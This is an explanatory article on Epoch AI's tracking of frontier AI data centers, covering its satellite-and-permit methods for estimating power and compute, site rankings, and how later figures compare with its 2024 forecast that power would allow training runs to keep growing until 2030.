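# Epoch AI's tracking of frontier data centers and its forecasts of gigawatt sites

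## What Epoch AI tracks, and what a gigawatt of AI capacity means

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence and forecasts its development. One of its public databases covers AI data centers, the sites where companies keep the specialized chips that train and run their models. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate how much electrical power each site can draw, how much computing its chips can do, and when further buildings will open. It opened the database in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub ("the hub"). At the time, Epoch AI expected several sites to pass one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), during 2026. A site of that size draws enough electricity for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

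Epoch AI began with volunteers who started collecting information on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Donations now pay for most of its work. The largest donor by far is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which gave $2.74 million for the data center tracker alone in March 2026 and another $22.7 million in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

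Some of the companies whose sites Epoch AI tracks are also its clients. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, developed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, and run a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Epoch AI says it looks for full editorial independence when it chooses partners, but it has admitted a mistake in how it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. These ties are a reason to check its site estimates against other evidence, which outsiders can do because the entries for individual sites include dated images, sources and often the calculations.

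### Why outsiders need their own figures

Companies announcing a data center tend to give the capacity of the finished campus. The campus opens building by building, often over several years, and companies do not always make clear when each stage opens.

Power figures for the same site can differ widely, as they do for Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, whose chips Anthropic uses. *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (DataCenterNews, 2025) reported that the campus had become "fully operational" in October 2025 and would ultimately draw 2.2 GW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts seven working buildings at that date, out of about 30 planned, with 398 MW for their computing hardware. A year later, the count was 18 buildings and 1,037 MW. Some of the gap between 398 MW and 2.2 GW may come from what each figure includes, but most of it came from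 buildings Amazon had not finished or started.

The same thing happened in Abilene, Texas, at the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's timeline in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows one building operating in September 2025, two in December, four in May 2026, six in September and all eight on November 1. An Oracle executive told investors on September 10 that the company had delivered six buildings. But Oracle gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI inferred one from how long an earlier building took to get from a similar state to operation.

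### Power, computing and their units

Watts measure power, the rate at which a site uses electricity. Epoch AI's gigawatt figures describe capacity, the most power a site can draw, and "operational capacity" means what it can draw already. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that drew 1 GW continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that sites consume on average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW site would use roughly 5 to 7 terawatt-hours a year.

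Capacity itself has two measures. IT power is the capacity available to the computing hardware: the chips and the servers and network equipment around them. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links the two with a ratio, peak PUE (PUE stands for power usage effectiveness):

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

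Data center operators more often quote ordinary PUE, which is the energy a facility uses over a period such as a year, divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE is the same ratio for power capacity instead of energy use, and Epoch AI expects it to be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

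At Abilene, for example, each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, or 824 MW in total. Epoch AI had six sources for facility power, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. That puts the campus at 1,176 MW, or about 1.2 GW, and implies a peak PUE of 1.43. The lowest and highest of the six values would put the campus at 1.1 and 1.5 GW.

"A 1 GW site" can therefore mean a site with 1 GW of facility power or one with 1 GW of IT power. The first takes seven buildings of the Abilene type, and the second takes ten. When Epoch AI launched the hub, it made its forecasts in facility power and listed Abilene among the sites that would pass 1 GW in 2026. Its rankings now use IT power, and the complete Abilene campus has 824 MW of that. The forecast and the ranking are consistent, but a reader comparing them could easily conclude that Abilene had fallen short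 of its planned size.

Companies often give a site's capacity in gigawatts without saying whether they mean IT power or facility power. Epoch AI warns in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that published capacities for the Stargate sites mix the two measures. The developer Vantage gives 1.4 GW of IT power for its campus in Shackelford County, Texas, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power, given the hot summers and the type of cooling. OpenAI has also disclosed its total computing capacity in gigawatts, an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI judges in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that this most likely means IT power.

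Power is only a rough guide to how much computing a site can do, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI therefore also measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100e is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which applies only with sparsity, a shortcut that most training runs do not use.

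Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s. The whole site totals 1,019,000 H100e. New Carlisle has more IT power, 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100e, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

A training run is the computation that produces one AI model. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP measures a total and H100e measures a rate, like energy and power. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Abilene could perform that many operations in just under three days at its theoretical peak. An actual run would take longer because chips rarely sustain their peak rate and operators may divide a site among many jobs.

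### Four kinds of statement about future capacity

Gigawatt figures for coming years come from four kinds of reasoning, and each can fail in its own way.

In its August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* ("the 2024 report"), Epoch AI argued that power supply would allow training runs to keep growing until 2030. This is an estimate of what is feasible, so it could be true even if no company chose to build that much.

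In a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier found that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the record of late November 2026, 1,246 MW, doubled again at that rate, the largest site would have about 2.5 GW in autumn 2027. That figure extrapolates the trend and isn't based on plans for a particular site. The largest site that Epoch AI expects from actual construction plans is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which reaches 2,263 MW, but not until the second quarter of 2028, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI has pointed to a similar gap in computing capacity, where the record has doubled every seven months. In *Largest AI Data Center*, it expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, until the second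 half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend.

A forecast from a construction schedule starts with what is visible at a particular site. In May 2026, images showed the foundations of several of the last 14 buildings at New Carlisle. The first 16 had taken 22 months to go from a similar state to operation, so Epoch AI forecast that the last 14 would be operating in March 2028. It took the power capacity from an air quality permit also dated May 2026. Such a forecast goes wrong if the builders work faster or slower than before, or if the owner changes the plan.

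OpenAI announced that two Stargate sites, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. In April 2026 Epoch AI projected that Milam County would reach its full 1.2 GW at the end of 2028. It gave no completion date for Lordstown, where it could see cleared land but no large data center under construction. Epoch AI puts Lordstown at 0.3 GW at most, so its total is close to OpenAI's, but the two differ on when the capacity will exist.

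### From 13 sites to 99

Before the hub, Epoch AI maintained a database of more than 500 groups of AI chips, first called "AI Supercomputers" and later "GPU clusters" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common AI chips). Epoch AI compiled it mainly from company disclosures and press reports, and estimated that the database covered 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. It has since replaced the database with the hub, for which it checks such reports against satellite images and permits.

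At its launch on November 4, 2025, the hub held 13 sites, all in the United States. Together they had about 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI estimated was about 15% of the AI computing capacity chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The hub grew to 75 sites by August 4, 2026, and to 86 by September 16, when Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 44% of global AI computing. On November 30 it listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

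Epoch AI estimates that its hub covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It compares the hub's capacity with a total from its own database of chip sales to get this share. The 13 sites that Epoch AI added after mid-September raised the central estimate by only two percentage points, presumably because many were small and the world's stock of chips was growing too.

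Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so low coverage would not necessarily mean that giant sites were missing. It says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing. It mostly limits the hub to sites that opened in 2024 or later, and it includes a planned site only once construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. The definition of a site is partly a convention. Epoch AI groups buildings that are near each other, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A site can therefore include several separate campuses, as Meta's Prometheus in Ohio does.

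These were the five largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's list of November 30, 2026:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

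Two of the five sites exceed a gigawatt of IT power. A third, Abilene, exceeds a gigawatt only when measured by facility power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are below a gigawatt at either of Epoch AI's default ratios.

The ranking can change within days. Three days earlier, on November 27, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW, and Prometheus was not in the top five. Such jumps reflect when Epoch AI revised an entry, which can be well after the capacity came into use. According to the changelog, *AI data centers updates*, Abilene's entry was 421 MW until October 28, when Epoch AI raised it to 618 MW, the figure Oracle had given investors seven weeks earlier. Four days later, Epoch AI raised it again, to 824 MW.

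## Why the 2024 report expected power to allow growth until 2030

When Epoch AI published the 2024 report, the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that this pace could continue, and that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI considered four possible limits and expected power to be the first to constrain growth.

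Power would allow training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Chip production, which depends on how fast manufacturers expand packaging and memory production, would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The world's text, images, audio and video would provide enough data for 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³². Latency, the time it takes signals to pass through a model's successive steps, would cap runs at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³².

The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data all fall short of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the claim depends on the middle of each range. It also leaves open whether any developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

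### The power one run would need

Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip is rated at 700 W, but its share of the servers, network and cooling brings that to 1,700 W. The cluster therefore needed about 27 MW.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected its power needs to grow much less, for three reasons:

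- Chips had been improving by a factor of 1.28 a year in computing per watt, which would make them about 4 times more efficient by 2030.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, for another factor of 2.
- Runs had been getting 20% longer each year. By 2030 they would last 3 times as long, or about seven months, which spreads the same work over more days.

Together these give a factor of 24:

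27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

For comparison, all US data centers together drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024, and the largest aluminum smelters need about 1 GW.

### The power one developer could get

Epoch AI thought a single campus could likely get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the press had reported plans by Microsoft and OpenAI for a 5 GW campus. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be hard. A 5 GW campus could still complete the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run if the run lasted more than 300 days.

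A network of sites could draw on more power. Epoch AI put the capacity of all US data centers at about 40 GW and assumed growth of 15% a year, to about 90 GW in 2030. Websites, cloud services and other uses would take 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might hold 33% of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one run, or 26% of the total:

(90 GW − 60 GW) × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

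After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gave a range of 2 to 45 GW. The central estimate is only about a third more than the 6 GW the run needs. Chip production is less of a constraint, since the central estimate of chip supply would allow a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 4.5 times the target.

A network helps only if its sites can train the same model together, which requires them to exchange updates once per batch of data. Epoch AI considered an extreme case in which 11,000 km of fiber joins data centers across the US. Each exchange would take 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could include about 240 million updates, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The links must also carry a lot of data, but Epoch AI expected bandwidth to be easier to obtain than power. According to Epoch AI, as of June 2026 companies had trained models across several campuses, but not at the largest scale.

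### Testing the premises

The table changes one premise at a time and repeats the arithmetic, with six years of growth.

| Premise | 2024 value | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of US data center capacity | 15% | 10% | Available power falls from 8 to 3 GW |
| | | 30% | Available power rises to 35 GW |
| Largest company's share of AI capacity | 33% | 15% | Available power falls to 4 GW |
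| Yearly gain in chip efficiency | 28% | 40% | Power needed falls from 6 to 3 GW |
| Yearly growth in the length of runs | 20% | 10% | Power needed rises to 10 GW |

The growth rate of data center capacity matters most because AI gets the capacity left over from other uses. Epoch AI assumed 15% annual growth, based on forecasts by utilities and analysts, and called this arguably conservative. Capacity in North America had grown by about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and builders planned 32% for 2024 and 2025.

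The 26% share looks too high, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 8% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide. If all of OpenAI's chips were in the US, and the US had half to three quarters of the world's, OpenAI's US share would be 11% to 17%. Google or another company may have had a larger share. The 80% share for training is also a peak, reached at the start of a large training run. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that AI power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users).

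Epoch AI revisited efficiency and run length in August 2025 with EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry. Their report, *Scaling Intelligence*, cites efficiency gains of 26% a year across 47 chips and 40% a year across nine of the most widely used AI chips. Their forecast uses 33% to 52% a year, where the higher figure includes a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. The 2024 report's factors of 4 and 2 together amount to 41% a year, so the efficiency assumption barely changed. But EPRI and Epoch AI warned that 8-bit training might not double efficiency in practice.

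They were less optimistic about longer runs. Many runs already exceeded 100 days, and a developer that trains for most of a year can't use the better methods that appear in the meantime. They expected run length to grow by 10% to 20% a year, so the 2024 value is now the top of the range.

### Grid delays and on-site gas

New power plants were affordable compared with the chips they would supply. The 2024 report estimated that a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost roughly $17,000. Even if developers had to pay for all the plants, power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030.

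The grid was harder to expand. Transmission lines took about ten years to complete, new plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would not exceed existing forecasts, although companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years.

A data center with its own gas plant can start before its grid connection is ready. After xAI doubled the first Colossus site in Memphis to 200,000 chips, it relied on gas generators while it waited for a 300 MW grid supply, which EPRI expected in fall 2025. EPRI also cites a news report of a lawsuit against xAI for running more than 400 MW of gas turbines without permits.

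Developers now propose the same thing at a larger scale. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026), a survey of proposals over 100 MW, found that the largest projects of early 2026 still planned to generate all their power off the grid. Plans that combine a grid connection with on-site generation were becoming more common. Many of these proposals may never be built, but they suggest that a large site no longer has to wait out a five-year queue before it opens. Gas plants still need fuel, and NextEra's chief executive warned in 2024 that pipelines could be an obstacle.

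### Whether power or money is scarcer

The 2024 report did not analyze investment in depth. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines the question, using Anthropic as a test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Hutcheson found nearly $50 billion of debt behind that program. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and lent another $15.2 billion to build five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power.

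Much of this borrowing depended on suppliers with stronger finances. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Most of that debt carries 5.75% interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, but charged 8.5%, partly because they would be repaid last. Google gave similar support for the rent on the data centers.

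Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and that sites that already have a large power connection, permits and equipment are scarcer. Anthropic's partners used several developers to prepare such sites in parallel.

However, The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI computing, described capital as the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 6 GW for one training run in 2030 would cost up to $300 billion. The largest technology companies are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

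Power still looks like a tighter constraint than money for a leading developer backed by a rich supplier. Hutcheson's argument leaves open whether the same is true for smaller companies, or for a cluster several times larger than any built so far.

### The projections against later figures

EPRI and Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest training run would need more than 4 GW by 2030, and Epoch AI's summary gave a range of 4 to 16 GW. They divided the growth in training compute by the growth in efficiency and in run length. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, power needs would grow about 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW falls within their range, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Epoch AI used much the same method and data both times. The 2025 forecast is also little evidence of feasibility, because it does not model limits on supply.

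They projected that all US AI data centers together would grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 report. Capacity in late 2026 suggests that 30 GW was too low. The hub's 99 sites had 20.4 GW of facility power. Some of those sites are outside the US, but the hub covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing. If the rest uses as much power per unit of computing, the world total is about 44 GW.

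EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that the US has half the world's AI capacity. Human Progress quotes an older Epoch AI finding of about 75%, for a database that covered only part of the world's capacity. Those shares would give the US 22 to 33 GW, already close to the 2024 report's figure for 2030. With the full range of estimates for the hub's coverage, the US total could be from 13 to 51 GW. Still, AI capacity would be less than 10 GW by now if it had grown at the 2024 report's rate of 47% a year from a base of 3 GW.

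The record for IT power at a single site has also grown quickly, doubling every ten months, while the record for computing has doubled every seven. These rates equal 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, which implies that computing per watt rose about 43% a year. Epoch AI measures computing in 8-bit arithmetic throughout, so a switch to lower precision can't explain the gain.

However, the 43% is uncertain, because Epoch AI fitted the computing trend to only ten data points, several of which are successive records at the same site. When it varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, which would put the efficiency gain anywhere from zero to more than 100%. Comparing two sites directly gives a much lower figure. The first Colossus site had about 150 MW of facility power for 100,000 H100s in September 2024, or 1,500 W each. Abilene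 now needs about 1,150 W for the same computing, an improvement of only 13% a year. Two sites can't establish a trend either, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the 2024 report's 28% was too cautious.

Known construction plans also fall short of the power trend. If the record kept doubling every ten months, the largest site would have about 4.2 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to reach 2.263 GW. Growth to Fairwater's level would mean doubling about every 20 months. A company could still start a larger site that opens in 2028, since some take less than two years to build. But after reviewing the known candidates, Epoch AI concluded that the computing record was unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028.

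Even the slower pace is consistent with the 2024 report's range of 1 to 5 GW for one campus. At Epoch AI's default ratio, Fairwater would have about 2.7 GW of facility power, roughly the middle of that range, more than two years before the end of 2030.

### What developers have actually used

Sites can keep growing even if the largest training runs don't, because companies also use the sites for experiments and inference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this figure includes the later stages of training.

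If the computation used by the largest training run quadruples every year and reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, the largest run of 2026 would take about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models therefore took at most an eighth of that, although some of them were among the most capable models available. A developer can evidently make a better model without a larger run. OpenAI had already done so with GPT-5, which took about a sixth as much computation as the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's data as republished on *Power & grid demand*.

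Kaplan's statement does not show that fourfold growth has ended, because it covers most of one company's released models, while the trend concerns the largest run by any developer. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies may also have larger undisclosed runs.

The statement makes the recent trend harder to trust. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train Claude. If they have made the same mistake with other companies, the largest training runs have grown more slowly than published estimates suggest.

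A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest known to Epoch AI in September 2026. If Grok 4's is still the largest at the end of 2026, runs would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030. A developer starting from 10²⁶ FLOP would need nearly sevenfold growth each year. Developers may also choose to go more slowly for safety reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal Kaplan was responding to, which was that companies agree on limits for their models and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

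## How satellite images and permits become estimates of power and compute

Epoch AI has to find a site before it can estimate the site's capacity. The Stargate campus in Abilene was easy to find because it was already in the older database of chip clusters. Epoch AI learns of other sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and other organizations' databases, and finds some by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. When they knew only that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those on Amazon's campus in Indiana.

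Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from other large, flat buildings, such as warehouses and factories, by looking for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling units usually stand outside, around the building or on its roof, and have visible fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, look like rows of boxes along the building. The substation connects the site to the grid. In the US it is usually an open gray slab covered with electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside its own building.

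### Dating the construction

Epoch AI used free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 to date the land clearing, the first walls and the finished roofs at Abilene. New images arrive about every three days, though clouds can hide the site. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, which Epoch AI buys and has only for scattered dates. It sometimes also uses drone footage.

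Permits and company documents provide details that the images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly often much lower, so Epoch AI checks it against other evidence. Permit applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. For Abilene, the developer Crusoe published the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report.

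Company statements need checking too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author had worked on the hub, describes a case in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. The developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that its data center's steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also postponed completion of the first phase from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

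A building with a finished roof still needs interior work, servers and network connections. By default, Epoch AI assumes this takes 150 days. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI postpones the opening date until there is evidence of both. At one point, it listed 412 MW of IT power for the four working buildings at Abilene. The other four already had roofs, so counting every roofed building would have doubled the figure.

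The default can be far too short when equipment is late. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a building in northern China that was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers. A crane was still over it in March 2026, and the first convincing signs of operation appeared in May, almost 15 months after the structure was finished.

### From cooling units to power

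Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power they can use. Epoch AI took specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted models that predict a unit's capacity from its type and visible features, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It then calculates:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

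The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that power supplies and lighting also produce. Facility power is then IT power multiplied by peak PUE. Epoch AI uses default ratios of 1.2 and 1.4 unless it has better evidence about a site. For example, air cooling tends to need a higher ratio than cooling towers, which evaporate water.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW each. A permit for the same building states the capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 W of cooling:

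144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. Total cooling is between IT power and facility power, so at a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power could be from 175 to 210 MW. It would be lower still if Google keeps some of the towers as spares.

### From power to chips, computing and cost

When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can calculate IT power without the cooling units:

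IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Server power includes each chip's share of the memory and other hardware in its server. The factor of 1.14 covers the IT equipment outside the AI servers.

Each building at Abilene has about 50,000 Blackwell chips. Its 103 MW of IT power implies about 1.8 kW of server power per chip:

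50,000 × 1.8 kW × 1.14 ≈ 103 MW

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak:

50,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 126,000 H100e

Dividing Epoch AI's total for the site by eight gives 127,000 H100e per building. Rounding in the chip count would explain the difference.

Epoch AI trusts the chip method more than the cooling method, but it seldom has a chip count. It usually estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs. It infers the type of chip from its estimates of which company owned which chips at the time, assuming that chips go into use one quarter after their sale. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it would assume Nvidia's B200. The resulting estimate of computing capacity combines any errors in the power and the choice of chip.

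There is also a risk of circular reasoning, because some of the ownership estimates come from the data center estimates. For instance, Epoch AI bases its figure for xAI's chips on its analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates a site.

Epoch AI's cost figures add no information about a site beyond its IT power, because Epoch AI multiplies that power by the same rate for every site, regardless of chips or local conditions. The rate is $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utilities. SpaceX reported in its *S-1/A*, a 2026 filing for its share offering, that Colossus 2 cost considerably less per megawatt to build than industry benchmarks, but Epoch AI's estimate for that site still uses the standard rate.

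### Errors and blind spots

The cooling model's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it could only compare the estimates with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a chip count. These estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the estimate for a new site could easily fall outside that range.

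Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power values are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, the range is about 710 to 1,400 MW, with a one in five chance that the true value lies outside it. An estimate near 1 GW therefore can't establish on its own that a site has passed 1 GW.

Part of the uncertainty comes from how operators run the equipment. A cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the predicted figure, depending on settings such as fan speed, which satellite images don't show. For the first Colossus site, the Federation of American Scientists found that Epoch AI's cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images show little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. This is still a fair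 criticism of the computing estimates, for which Epoch AI needs disclosures or sales data. It applies less to power capacity, because the equipment is visible and can be counted.

Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its cooling model returned 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW of facility power for all four buildings, but warned that this was more speculative than other estimates. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) gives the current projection, equivalent to about 2.7 GW, and no longer lists the cooling model as a source for the site.

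Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, although a single building can house tens of thousands of chips. The cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, so permits are especially important for Amazon's sites, such as New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects such buildings to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

Many local governments don't publish permits online, and companies can change their plans after filing them. Without permits, Epoch AI has little evidence about buildings where construction hasn't started. It can also miss small or obscure sites.

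Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret, so even a good estimate of a site's capacity may not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia and lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible owner and user of the chips.

### The dispute over Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis offers a rare test of these estimates, because Epoch AI published one before the owner disclosed detailed figures. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk, whose company xAI built the site, announced that it was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world." Two days later, Epoch AI posted that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. It expected the site to reach 1 GW in May. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling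 capacity at 350 MW.

SpaceX acquired xAI in February and later described each phase of the site in its filing. The table compares SpaceX's figures with the timeline in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) as it stood in August. SpaceX reports "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the AI servers alone.

| Phase | Chips added | Compute power added, according to SpaceX | Total IT power, according to Epoch AI | Date in Epoch AI's timeline |
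|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | October 2025 |
| Second cluster | 110,000 | 220 MW | 490 MW | April 2026 |
| Next expansion | at least 220,000 | over 400 MW | 946 MW | June 2026 |

Epoch AI's totals match SpaceX's almost exactly, but only because Epoch AI used SpaceX's filing to revise its timeline. Adding up SpaceX's figures gives 210, 430 and 830 MW, and multiplying these by Epoch AI's standard factor of 1.14 gives 239, 490 and 946 MW. Epoch AI made its January estimate months before the filing, so that estimate is evidence that the method works, but this match is not.

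The evidence supports that estimate well. The 350 MW of cooling is more than the first cluster needed but less than the two clusters needed together, which fits Epoch AI's dates, with the first cluster running in January and the second by early April. SpaceX's figures for the first cluster imply about 2.2 kW of IT power per chip, so 350 MW of cooling could support about 160,000 chips at full power, far fewer than 550,000.

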